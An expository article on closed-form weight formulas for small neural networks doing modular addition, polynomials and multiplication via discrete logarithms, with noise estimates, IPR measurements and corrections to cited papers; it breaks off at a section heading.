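# Closed-form network solutions for modular multiplication, polynomials and sums of many operands

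## Modular addition with periodic weights

Modular arithmetic uses the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is the modulus, and counting wraps round to 0 on reaching p. On a 12-hour clock, which works modulo 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Addition modulo p has become a standard test problem in research on how neural networks learn. All its questions and answers fit in a table of p² entries generated by one short rule, so researchers can work out how a trained network's weights produce the answers.

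Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer trained on modular addition does the task. They found that the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, represents numbers as sine and cosine waves. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, instead gave a closed-form solution for a simpler network, meaning a formula for every weight that lets the network add modulo p without training.

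### The network

The network receives each operand (each of the two numbers to add) as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 at the number's position, counting from 0, and 0 everywhere else. Modulo 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The encoding doesn't represent size or order, so the vector for 3 is no closer to the vector for 4 than to the vector for 1.

Behind the inputs sit N hidden units, and N is the width of the network. Hidden unit k holds one weight $U_{kn}$ for each possible value n of the first operand and one weight $V_{km}$ for each possible value m of the second. A pair of one-hot inputs simply selects one weight of each sort. The unit adds the two and squares the sum. A second layer of weights, the readout, then combines the N squares into a score for every possible answer q:

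$$f_q(n,m)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} W_{qk}\,\bigl(U_{kn}+V_{km}\bigr)^2$$

The network's answer is the q with the highest score. Without the squaring, each score would be a function of n plus a function of m, and no set of such scores can put the right answer first for every pair. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) uses p = 97 and N = 500 for most of its experiments. At that size, the network has 145,500 weights for a table of 9,409 pairs.

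### Gromov's weights and the term that survives

Gromov makes every weight a cosine of the number it belongs to:

$$U_{kn}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}n+\varphi_k\Bigr),\qquad V_{km}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}m+\psi_k\Bigr),\qquad W_{qk}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}q+\varphi_k+\psi_k\Bigr)$$

Unit k has the same frequency in all three places. Frequencies repeat after p units, so a wide network holds several copies of each wave with different phases. The input phases $\varphi_k$ and $\psi_k$ are random, independent and uniform over the circle, while the readout phase has to equal their sum. For addition, p need not be prime. The amplitude A only sets the scale of the scores, and $A=(2/N)^{1/3}$ brings the right score to about 1. (Doshi and colleagues print the exponent as −1/3, but their own expansion has the factor 2/N in front, which requires +1/3.)

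To see why these weights add, write a, b and c for the three angles inside the cosines. Squaring the sum in a hidden unit gives

$$(\cos a+\cos b)^2 = 1+\tfrac12\cos 2a+\tfrac12\cos 2b+\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b)$$

The readout multiplies this by cos c, and the identity $\cos x\cos y=\tfrac12\cos(x-y)+\tfrac12\cos(x+y)$ splits each product into two waves. Nine terms result:

| Angle | Amplitude | Random phase left over |
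|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 1/2 | none |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | 2φ + 2ψ |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | −2ψ |
| a − b + c | 1/2 | 2φ |
| 2a − c | 1/4 | φ − ψ |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | 3φ + ψ |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | ψ − φ |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | φ + 3ψ |
| c | 1 | φ + ψ |

In the first row the phases cancel, leaving $\tfrac12\cos\bigl(2\pi k(n+m-q)/p\bigr)$. Summed over a full set of frequencies, this term is nonzero only when q is the correct answer. For example, when p = 5, the answer to 3 + 4 is 2. For q = 2, n + m − q is 5, so every angle is a multiple of 2π and the five cosines sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. For q = 1, n + m − q is 6, and the cosines sum to 1 + 0.31 − 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.31 = 0. They also sum to 0 for the other wrong answers.

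The remaining eight terms are cosines with a random phase that differs from unit to unit, so they mostly cancel when summed over the units (random-phase cancellation). Their sum grows only like √N, while the spike grows like N.

It depends on the two input phases being independent. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a network that applies the same input weights to both operands, which forces φ = ψ. The terms in 2a − c and 2b − c then have no leftover phase, so they add up too. They prove that even with perfectly balanced phases, the scores have false peaks at 2n and 2m, each half as high as the true peak at n + m. The network still answers correctly, but with a smaller margin.

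### How much noise remains

The table of terms is enough to estimate the error at finite width. A cosine with a uniformly random phase has mean 0 and variance 1/2, so a term of amplitude r contributes r²/2. The squared amplitudes of the eight unwanted terms sum to 4 × 1/16 + 3 × 1/4 + 1 = 2, which makes a variance of 1 per hidden unit. Over N independent units the variances add up to N. The three weights in each product carry the common factor A³ = 2/N, whose square multiplies the variance, and the result is

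$$N\cdot\Bigl(\frac{2}{N}\Bigr)^2=\frac{4}{N}$$

against a signal of 1. One detail needs checking, because 2a − c and 2b − c carry opposite phases and so are not independent. Their joint contribution is a cosine in n + m − q, which sums to zero over the frequencies for any wrong answer. In the right answer's score it raises the variance slightly, to 4.25/N.

The noise in a wrong score therefore has a standard deviation of 2/√N. Doshi and colleagues also state that the formula's error is of order 1/√N. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built networks from Gromov's formula at p = 97 and measured their accuracy over 40 random draws of the phases, once with squaring and once with ReLU. ReLU, the more usual activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

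| Width N | Noise, 2/√N | Accuracy with squaring | Accuracy with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 19.5% | 4.2% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 0.18 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 256 | 0.13 | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| 512 | 0.09 | 100.0% | 99.99% |

The estimate fits the column for squaring reasonably well. There are 96 wrong answers, and the largest of 96 random errors typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. At N = 16 this largest error is about 1.25, which is more than the signal. Sixteen units also cover only a third of the distinct frequencies, so the spike is less sharp. At N = 128 the largest error is about 0.44, and mistakes become very rare. With more operands there are more unwanted terms, so the width has to grow too.

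With ReLU, the same weights need roughly three to four times the width. Gromov had seen that they work but had no proof. Swaroop and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, have since proved it for the limit of large width. The weights work because ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|) and, as He and colleagues point out, the x part cancels when the phases are balanced, so |x| takes the place of the square. They also replaced the activation function in a network already trained with ReLU at p = 23. The network still got every answer right with |x| or x², but its accuracy fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is chance among 23 answers.

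### Grokking and the training fraction

A formula shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. To test this, a researcher trains the network on a random fraction α of the p² pairs, called the training fraction, and tests it on the rest. Networks on this task often fit all the training pairs early while still failing on the test pairs. Test accuracy climbs towards 100% only much later, and quite abruptly. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

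Gromov's network groks under plain gradient descent at α = 0.49, with no penalty on large weights. If α is too small, the network memorises the training pairs but never generalises. He could not locate the threshold precisely because grokking takes extremely long near it. The threshold also depends on the training method. AdamW, an adaptive form of gradient descent that usually includes weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights), needs less data and fewer steps. Swaroop's ReLU networks, trained with AdamW on 30% of the pairs at p = 97, exceeded 99.9% accuracy on the rest.

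### Measuring periodicity

Comparing hundreds of trained units with cosines by eye is slow, so Gromov borrowed a number from the physics of localised waves, the inverse participation ratio (IPR). The discrete Fourier transform writes a weight vector w as a sum of waves, with a coefficient $\hat w_\nu$ for the strength of each frequency ν. Then

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_\nu|\hat w_\nu|^4}{\bigl(\sum_\nu|\hat w_\nu|^2\bigr)^2}$$

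The IPR is 1 if a single coefficient has all the strength and 1/p if all p coefficients are equally strong. Doshi and colleagues average it over the three weight vectors of each hidden unit (two input, one readout) and then over all units to describe the whole network.

Published IPR values follow two conventions. The full Fourier transform splits a real cosine into two equal coefficients, at the frequencies k and p − k, which gives an IPR of 1/2. This is why *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) measured averages of about 1/2 in trained networks. On the same scale, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) puts unstructured weights at 0.02 to 0.03. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), by the same four researchers as *To Grok or Not to Grok*, gives an IPR of 1 for the formula's weights, which is correct if the two mirror frequencies count as one.

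The IPR rises from the start of training, and in Gromov's runs it rises faster at about the time of grokking. It levels off somewhat below the value for the exact formula, so some noise remains in the weights. He and colleagues, who trained at α = 0.75 with strong weight decay, attribute the rise to a kind of pruning in which one frequency in each unit keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. The test loss drops sharply as this happens.

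Doshi and colleagues tested whether the high-IPR units are responsible for generalisation. They gave 35% of the training pairs random wrong answers and trained a network that memorised these and still got nearly all test pairs right. Removing units one at a time from the lowest IPR upwards destroyed the memorised wrong answers and left test accuracy high. Removing them from the highest IPR downwards had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that high-IPR units do the generalising in a trained network, but IPR is much weaker as a predictor of whether a network will generalise. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, IPR also rose in all five networks trained on purely random labels and in all seven transformer runs that never grokked.

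### What an exact formula allows

Gromov's solution lets researchers check more than whether trained weights look periodic. It makes three predictions about each unit, any of which can fail separately: all three weight vectors share one frequency, they have a cosine shape, and the readout phase equals the sum of the input phases.

The phase rule is the best-confirmed part of the formula. In Gromov's trained networks, the difference between the readout phase and the sum of the input phases clusters tightly around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Training can also adjust individual phases for better cancellation, so trained networks reach full accuracy at a smaller width than networks with random phases. He et al. found single-frequency cosines and the same phase rule in ReLU networks whose two operands share input weights, so the readout phase is twice the input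 phase. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports both features in networks with separate input weights for the two operands.

The cosine shape holds less reliably. Swaroop's ReLU networks learned input weights close to square waves, which jump between two levels. The frequencies still matched in every clearly periodic unit, and the phase rule held almost exactly. Networks trained with 30% wrong labels scored 0.40% on unseen pairs. When Swaroop replaced their weights with ideal waves, keeping only each unit's measured frequency and phases, they scored 95.8%, so the trained networks already contained most of the solution.

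*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single ReLU unit trained without weight decay need not settle on a single frequency. This setting is very different from the wide networks above, but the result rules out the simplest explanation for single-frequency weights, that training on modular addition forces every unit to learn them.

Modular addition has a formula for the network's weights, and training comes close to it. In 2023 Gromov had no such formula for multiplication, although his network learned to multiply. A formula using discrete logarithms followed a year later. On the polynomial n³ + nm² + m, his network never exceeded 1% accuracy on unseen pairs. Which other operations have a formula like the one for addition, and do trained networks find it?

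## Functions that reduce to a sum of one-variable functions

Gromov's 2023 paper already takes the formula beyond addition. Suppose that each operand first goes through a function of its own, f₁ for n and f₂ for m, and that the network has to add the two results:

$$f(n,m)=f_1(n)+f_2(m)\ \bmod p$$

In n² + m², for example, both functions are squaring. Gromov replaces n by f₁(n) and m by f₂(m) inside the input cosines and leaves the readout alone:

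$$U_{kn}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}f_1(n)+\varphi_k\Bigr),\qquad V_{km}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}f_2(m)+\psi_k\Bigr)$$

The proof for addition applies without changes, and the remaining term becomes $\tfrac12\cos\bigl(2\pi k(f_1(n)+f_2(m)-q)/p\bigr)$. For n² + m², the input weights become cosines of 2πkn²/p and 2πkm²/p, each with its random phase. Gromov reports 100% accuracy with these weights.

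### Why the substitution is free

A one-hot vector selects one column of U, so the number n serves only as an address in a table. In the new network, the column at address n is a copy of column f₁(n) of the addition network. Modulo 7, a hidden unit with frequency k = 1 and phase 0 gets these weights for squaring (without the factor A):

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
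| n² mod 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |

For the pair (3, 5), the hidden units receive the columns that the addition network uses for 2 and 4. All the scores, including their noise, are therefore the same as for 2 + 4, and the network answers 6. This is correct because 3² + 5² = 34, which is 6 modulo 7. So if a network is wide enough to add every pair correctly, a network of the same width can solve every problem of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m). The two functions don't have to be polynomials and could even be lists of p random numbers.

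The copying does not depend on the activation function, so the proof by Wang and colleagues that the cosine weights work with ReLU at large width also covers any f₁ and f₂.

The substitution requires a free table entry for each number. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) studied a network without one in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*. Their network receives each number a as a fixed point on the unit circle in the complex plane, at the angle 2πa/p. A hidden unit can only multiply the two points by weights, add them and raise the sum to a fixed power k. Such a network can produce only k + 1 different waves over the table of pairs, regardless of its width, but a² + b² contains all p² possible waves. The network stayed at chance level even on its training pairs when tested with p = 97 and values of k from 2 to 6.

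The researchers then replaced the fixed points with a table of trainable complex numbers, one for each value of each operand. With this change, the network learned a² + b² at every power and from every random starting point. In an ordinary network with one-hot inputs, the first layer already holds such a table for every hidden unit.

The substituted weights form a single cosine when plotted against n², but they no longer look like a wave when plotted against n. Kam and colleagues use the Gauss sum, a classical result on sums of squares, to show that a wave in n² contains every frequency in n. A short calculation from the same result gives such a cosine an IPR of about 1.5/p, which is 0.015 at p = 97. This is no higher than the IPR of unstructured weights, so measuring IPR in the usual way reveals no structure in the first layer of a perfect network for n² + m².

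### Outer functions with an inverse

Gromov's second extension puts a function F around the sum, so that the task is F(f₁(n) + f₂(m)) mod p. If F is invertible, meaning that it sends different numbers to different numbers, its inverse goes into the readout:

$$W_{qk}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}F^{-1}(q)+\varphi_k+\psi_k\Bigr)$$

Here the readout row for answer q is a copy of the row that the addition network uses for the sum F⁻¹(q). Modulo 7, for example, the fifth power sends the numbers 0 to 6 to 0, 1, 4, 5, 2, 3 and 6, which are all different. For (n + m)⁵ with n = 4 and m = 5, the sum is 2 and the right answer is 4. The row for answer 4 is a copy of the addition row for 2, so it gets the highest score.

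For a prime p, the map from x to xᵉ modulo p is invertible exactly when e and p − 1 have no common factor greater than 1. Cubing is invertible modulo 23 but not modulo 97, because 3 divides 96 but not 22. Squaring is never invertible modulo an odd prime, since s and −s have the same square.

When F, f₁ and f₂ are all invertible, they make no difference to training either. They only relabel the inputs and outputs of addition, and relabelling doesn't change the distribution of the random initial weights or of the randomly chosen training pairs. For Gromov's network, 2n + 3m is therefore exactly as hard to learn as n + m.

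This argument needs separate input weights for the two operands. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers that use the same table of input vectors for both operands. At p = 97, these learned a + b from 30% of the pairs but needed 50% for 2a + b and 40% for 2a + 3b. The difference is probably at least partly because a network with a shared table can't simply store the vector for 2a as the entry for a, since b uses the same entries.

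Relabelling also fails for squaring, because n and −n need equal columns and training has to find each column separately. Kam and colleagues also trained a ReLU network of width 256 with one-hot inputs. It generalised relatively quickly on the easier linear sums, but on a² + b² and three other tasks with squares or products, it generalised 3,700 to 7,500 steps after memorising the training pairs. The formula needs no extra width for n² + m², but training may well take longer.

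### The missing half of (n + m)²

If F is not invertible, F⁻¹(q) can have several values or none. Gromov's example is (n + m)². His formula puts a square root of q modulo p into the readout. A nonzero square has two roots, r and −r, but each readout row in the formula uses only one of them. The formula reaches only about 51% accuracy.

Modulo 97, the sum n + m takes each of the values 0 to 96 for exactly 97 pairs. Of these values, 49 are squares, namely 0 and 48 nonzero numbers with two roots each. The readout has one root for each square, so a row has a peak for only 49 of the 97 possible sums, or 50.5%. For the other 48, all the scores are noise, and the network is right only by luck. In general, Gromov expects an accuracy of about 100%/b for a function with b branches, where b is the number of different inputs that lead to the same output.

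### A readout that adds up the branches

Neither Gromov nor *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives a formula for outer functions without an inverse, but one is easy to derive. The readout is linear, so adding two of its rows adds their scores. The row for q can therefore be the sum of the addition rows for every s that F sends to q:

$$W_{qk}=A\sum_{s:\,F(s)=q}\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}s+\varphi_k+\psi_k\Bigr)$$

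Exactly one value of s equals the actual sum f₁(n) + f₂(m). Its row contributes a score of about 1 to the right answer, and all other rows contribute about 0. If F never takes the value q, the row for q is all zeros.

The function (n² + m)² modulo 7 needs both changes, a substitution in the first layer and a summed readout. Take n = 3 and m = 4. The first layer has the copied columns for squaring, so 3 acts as 2, and the sum is 2 + 4 = 6. The right answer is 36 mod 7 = 1. Without noise, the addition row for s = 6 gives seven cosines of 1, or a score of 1 after division by 7. The row for s = 1 gives

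$$1-0.22-0.90+0.62+0.62-0.90-0.22=0$$

and the remaining rows also give 0. The scores for the answers are then:

| Answer q | Square roots of q | Score with the smaller root only | Score with all roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 6 | none | 0 | 0 |

The network cannot determine an answer for this pair when the readout includes only the smaller roots, but it outputs 1 when the readout includes all roots.

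The price is noise. A row that combines b addition rows also combines their errors. Over a full set of frequencies these errors are practically uncorrelated, so the variance grows from 4/N to 4b/N and the standard deviation to

$$2\sqrt{b/N}$$

To keep the noise at the level of plain addition, the network needs b times the width, which means twice the width for squares.

The full set of frequencies matters more here than for addition. The proof by Wang and colleagues allows any nonzero frequencies, even the same one in every unit, because the right sum only has to score higher than each wrong sum. Adding rows can change this ranking. Modulo 7 with only the frequency k = 1, a sum of 2 should give the answer 4, whose roots are 2 and 5, but 4 scores 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. The answer 2, whose roots are 3 and 4, scores higher, at 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40.

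For squares, a suitable choice of phases avoids the extra noise. In the table of nine terms for addition, the term in a + b + c has the leftover phase 2φ + 2ψ. If φ + ψ is 0 in half of the units at each frequency and π in the other half, this leftover phase is always a multiple of 2π, and the term adds up to a second peak where n + m equals minus the chosen root, which is the missing branch. The other unwanted terms still cancel, so Gromov's readout with a single root now works for every pair. With fully random phases the second peak cancels too, but a network can adjust its phases during training.

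Since the summed readout works for any F, every function of the form F(f₁(n) + f₂(m)) has a closed-form solution. These functions are a very small share of all functions of two operands. There are p^{3p} ways to choose the three one-variable functions, while Gromov counts p^{p²} possible tables for two operands. At p = 97, the exponents are 291 and 9,409.

### What training finds

Gromov's plots show that a trained network uses both roots. He trained a network on (n + m)² with AdamW and plotted the score for a single answer q over all pairs (n, m). His formula uses a single root s, so it gives high scores along two lines, n + m = s and, because sums are taken modulo p, n + m = s + p. The trained network produced four lines, one pair for each root. For values of q that are not squares modulo p, the scores were noise. The first layer looked the same as for addition, as the formula predicts.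 The plots can't show whether the network added up the branches in its readout or adjusted its phases, since both would give four lines.

A harder case is (2n₁ + 3n₂)⁴ mod 97, which *Grokking Modular Polynomials* includes among its training experiments. The fourth power maps the 96 nonzero numbers to 24 values, each with four roots, so a readout with one root per answer would cover only 25 of the 97 sums, about 26%. The network used squaring as its activation function and had a width of 5,000. Trained on half of the pairs, it reached 100% accuracy on the rest. Its test loss was 0.00017 and its training loss was 0.00014, so it fitted the unseen pairs almost as closely as the training pairs.

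At this width, the summed readout has a noise of 0.06 against a signal of 1, so the formula would also answer every pair correctly. The paper reports losses and accuracies for this polynomial but no weights, so its results don't show how closely the trained network resembles the formula. The paper presents the polynomial as evidence for a wider claim that networks can learn every function of this form.

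The transformers trained by Furuta and colleagues provide some evidence about the weights, although their architecture is different. The researchers took Fourier transforms of the input table and of the output map from hidden units to scores, which acts as the readout. After training on a² + b², the input table used many frequencies, while the output map had only a few strong ones, as it does for addition. After training on (a + b)² or (a + b)³, the input table had the few strong frequencies, and the output map no longer resembled the one for addition. This agrees with the formulas, where f₁ and f₂ change the first layer and F changes the readout.

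The formula also explains why the input table for a² + b² consisted mostly of cosine waves. Since n and −n have the same square, they must have the same entry, and a table with this symmetry contains no sine waves. Furuta and colleagues found that the preference for one type of wave was stronger for even powers than for odd ones. However, they saw a similar effect in the input tables for (a + b)ⁿ, which the formula does not explain because it leaves the first layer unchanged for these functions.

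Multiplication, for which Gromov had no formula, doesn't fit this scheme because no choice of f₁, f₂ and F turns a sum modulo p into the product nm. When n = 1, each m gives a different product, so f₂ would have to map the p values of m to p different numbers, covering everything from 0 to p − 1. When n = 0, the sum f₁(0) + f₂(m) would then also take every value from 0 to p − 1, while the product stays at 0. F would therefore have to be 0 everywhere, and the network would output 0 for every input.

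## Modular multiplication through discrete logarithms

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, because log(xy) = log x + log y. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses the modular version, discrete logarithms, to convert the formula for addition into one for multiplication. Discrete logarithms add modulo p − 1 rather than p, and the formula treats 0 separately.

### Primitive roots and discrete logarithms

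Start with 1 and keep multiplying by 3 modulo 7. The results are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then 1 again. Every nonzero number appears once before the sequence repeats, which makes 3 a primitive root modulo 7. The number 2 is not a primitive root, since its powers are only 1, 2 and 4. Every prime has at least one primitive root g. The discrete logarithm of a nonzero number is the exponent that turns g into this number:

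| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm to base 3, modulo 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 5, we add their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. The powers of 3 modulo 7 repeat every six steps, so a logarithm of 9 is equivalent to 3, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. This is correct because 4 × 5 = 20, which is 6 modulo 7. Reducing 9 modulo 7 instead of modulo 6 would give the logarithm 2 and the wrong answer, 2.

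The same happens for every prime. Fermat's little theorem states that $g^{p-1}=1$ modulo p, so adding p − 1 to an exponent changes nothing. For nonzero numbers,

$$\log_g(n_1n_2)=\log_g n_1+\log_g n_2 \ \bmod (p-1)$$

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) uses p = 113 and g = 3. Replacing each number from 1 to 112 with its logarithm turns the multiplication table into the addition table modulo 112. The modulus p − 1 is even for every odd prime p, so it is almost never prime, but the addition formula works for any modulus.

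Powers are easy to include, because the logarithm of $n_1^a n_2^b$ is $a\log_g n_1+b\log_g n_2$. Modulo 7, 4² × 5³ has the logarithm 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, which is 5 modulo 6, so the answer is 5. Direct calculation gives 2 × 6 = 12, which is also 5. Division also works, since the exponent p − 2 has the same effect as −1 for nonzero numbers. For 4 ÷ 5, the logarithm is 4 − 5 = −1, or 5 modulo 6, so the result is 5. This is correct because 5 × 5 = 25, which is 4 modulo 7.

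### The weights

The network for $n_1^a n_2^b$ has the same structure as for addition. One of its N hidden units, number 0, deals with the number 0. The other N − 1 units have periodic weights. For nonzero i, j, q and k, the weights for the first operand, the second operand and the readout are

$$U_{ki}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p-1}\,a\log_g i+\varphi_k\Bigr),\qquad V_{kj}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p-1}\,b\log_g j+\psi_k\Bigr)$$

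$$W_{qk}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p-1}\log_g q+\varphi_k+\psi_k\Bigr),\qquad A=\Bigl(\tfrac{2}{N-1}\Bigr)^{1/3}$$

The phases $\varphi_k$ and $\psi_k$ are again random, independent and uniform. The weights that involve the number 0 or unit 0 are

$$U_{00}=V_{00}=W_{00}=1,\qquad U_{0i}=V_{0j}=W_{q0}=0,\qquad U_{k0}=V_{k0}=W_{0k}=0$$

The paper calls the three matrices P⁽¹⁾, P⁽²⁾ and Q and also shuffles the hidden units, which has no effect on the scores.

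Modulo 7, a periodic unit with k = 1, a = 1 and phase 0 has these weights for the first operand (without the factor A):

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | none | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Weight | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The weights don't look like a wave in this order, but in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 they are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which is one full cosine wave. For a = b = 1, the periodic part of the network is an addition network for the modulus p − 1 with its columns and readout rows reordered.

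With exponents a and b, unit k has frequency ak for the first operand, bk for the second and k in the readout, whereas all three are equal for plain multiplication. Each weight vector is still a single wave when the numbers are ordered by their logarithms. The power of a product needs no special readout, because (n₁n₂)² equals n₁²n₂² and the squares can go into the first layer. For (n₁ + n₂)², by contrast, the readout has to combine the two square roots of each answer.

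Copying columns extends the formula to any product of two one-variable functions, $g_1(n_1)\cdot g_2(n_2)$. Gromov had already observed that networks can learn all such products. For (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 3) modulo 7, for example, the column for n₁ = 4 copies the multiplication network's column for 5, and the column for n₁ = 6 copies its column for 0.

### From the weights to the answer

Suppose first that neither operand is 0. Unit 0 then receives 0 + 0 and contributes nothing. Write $x_k$ and $y_k$ for the angles inside the two input cosines and $z_k$ for the angle in the readout. The three weights in each product contribute the factor A³ = 2/(N − 1), so the score for a nonzero answer q is

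$$f_q(n_1,n_2)=\frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\cos z_k\,\bigl(\cos x_k+\cos y_k\bigr)^2$$

This expands into the same nine terms as for addition. The phases cancel only in $\tfrac12\cos(x_k+y_k-z_k)$, so what survives over many units is

$$f_q(n_1,n_2)\approx\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p-1}\bigl(a\log_g n_1+b\log_g n_2-\log_g q\bigr)\Bigr)$$

If q is the right answer, the bracket is a multiple of p − 1, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 1. For any other nonzero q, the cosines sum to 0 over a full set of frequencies. For 4 × 5 modulo 7, the logarithms add up to 9. The answer 6 has logarithm 3, so the difference is 6 and the six cosines for k = 0 to 5 sum to 6. The answer 1 has logarithm 0, so the difference is 9 and the cosines sum to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The score for the answer 0 is exactly 0 because its readout row has no connection to the periodic units.

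The noise estimate for addition also applies here with N − 1 in place of N, so the standard deviation of a wrong score is $2/\sqrt{N-1}$. At N = 500, this is 0.09, compared with a signal of 1. Multiplication modulo 97 therefore needs about the same width as addition modulo 97.

Frequencies must be chosen more carefully here than for addition modulo a prime, where any single nonzero frequency gives the correct answer a higher score than any other. With the modulus p − 1, a frequency that shares a factor greater than 1 with p − 1 gives several answers the same top score. For 4 × 5 modulo 7, the frequency k = 3 gives the top score to 3, 5 and 6, while k = 2 gives it to 1 and 6. Adding the two scores puts 6 alone at the top. Using all the frequencies avoids such ties, but a network with only a few must combine frequencies that don't leave a tie.

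### One or two zero inputs

No power of g is 0, so 0 has no logarithm. Assigning 0 an arbitrary logarithm wouldn't help, because 0 times any number is 0, but adding a fixed logarithm to different logarithms gives different results. Unit 0 handles this case by detecting zeros. It receives a 1 for each operand that is 0, squares the total and passes the result only to the answer 0.

| Operands equal to 0 | Output of unit 0 | Score for the answer 0 | Scores for nonzero answers |
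|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | about 1 for the right answer, noise for the rest |
| One | 1² = 1 | 1 | noise |
| Both | 2² = 4 | 4 | exactly 0 |

With two zeros, the periodic units receive nothing and there is no noise. With one zero, they still receive a cosine from the other operand. If the first operand is 0, a periodic unit contributes

$$A^3\cos z\,\cos^2 y=\frac{2}{N-1}\Bigl(\tfrac12\cos z+\tfrac14\cos(2y-z)+\tfrac14\cos(2y+z)\Bigr)$$

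All three terms have a random phase. Their squared amplitudes inside the bracket add up to 3/8, so the variance per unit is 3/16. Over all units, the variance of each score is 3/(4(N − 1)), which gives a standard deviation of 0.04 at N = 500. This is less than half the noise for two nonzero operands, and the signal is still 1. The network correctly outputs 0 at any reasonable width.

Nguyen avoided the problem by leaving 0 out of the task. His data set consists of the 112² = 12,544 pairs of nonzero numbers modulo 113.

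### Corrections to the printed formulas

The weights above differ in two places from those in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, which contains several apparent misprints:

| Place | Printed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of the periodic weights | (2/(N − 1)) to the power −1/3 | (2/(N − 1)) to the power +1/3 |
| Readout weights of the answer 0 | $Q_{k0}=0$ | $Q_{0k}=0$ |
| First cosine of the expansion in the appendix | 2π/p | 2π/(p − 1) |
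| Seventh cosine of the same expansion | leftover phase −2ψ⁽¹⁾ | leftover phase −2ψ⁽²⁾ |
| Score for the answer 0 with two zero inputs | 1 | 4 |
| IPR of the input weights | (4-norm / 1-norm)² | (4-norm / 2-norm)⁴ |

The most important correction is that the exponent should be positive. The factor in front of the paper's own expansion requires this, as with the addition formula by Doshi and colleagues. The paper's formula for sums of many operands also gives an exponent of +1/3 for two operands.

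The slip doesn't affect accuracy for addition, because it multiplies all scores by the same factor. In the multiplication formula, it doesn't scale the weights of unit 0, which are fixed at 1. At N = 500, the negative exponent makes the contributions of the periodic units about 62,000 times too large. When exactly one input is zero, the right answer still scores 1, but the noise rises from 0.04 to about 2,400. At p = 97, the network would fail on practically all 192 pairs with exactly one zero, and its accuracy over all 9,409 pairs would fall to 98%. The paper reports 100% accuracy for larger networks that contain these multipliers, so its code presumably used the correct amplitude.

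The errors in the two cosines do not affect the result, because both terms have random phases and cancel anyway. The readout misprint only leaves the weights from the periodic units to the answer 0 unspecified, and the rest of the derivation shows that these weights must be 0.

The printed IPR formula for the input weights is inconsistent with the paper's definition for addition and with its formula for the readout weights. Both versions give 1 when only one Fourier coefficient is nonzero, so checking them on a perfect wave doesn't reveal the mistake if the two mirror frequencies count as one. For a vector spread evenly over 96 coefficients, the correct definition gives 1/96, or about 0.010, while the printed one gives about 0.001. Using the printed formula for the input weights and the correct one for the readout weights would therefore make the input weights look less periodic than the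 readout weights.

Before taking the Fourier transform, the paper leaves out the entry for 0 and arranges the others in the order g¹, g², g³, … This step is essential because, in ordinary numerical order, a typical wave in the logarithm has an IPR of only about 1.5/p, like a wave in n². Nguyen states that the paper analysed its weights in the ordinary order, but the paper's definitions clearly include the rearrangement.

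### The logarithm is a stored table

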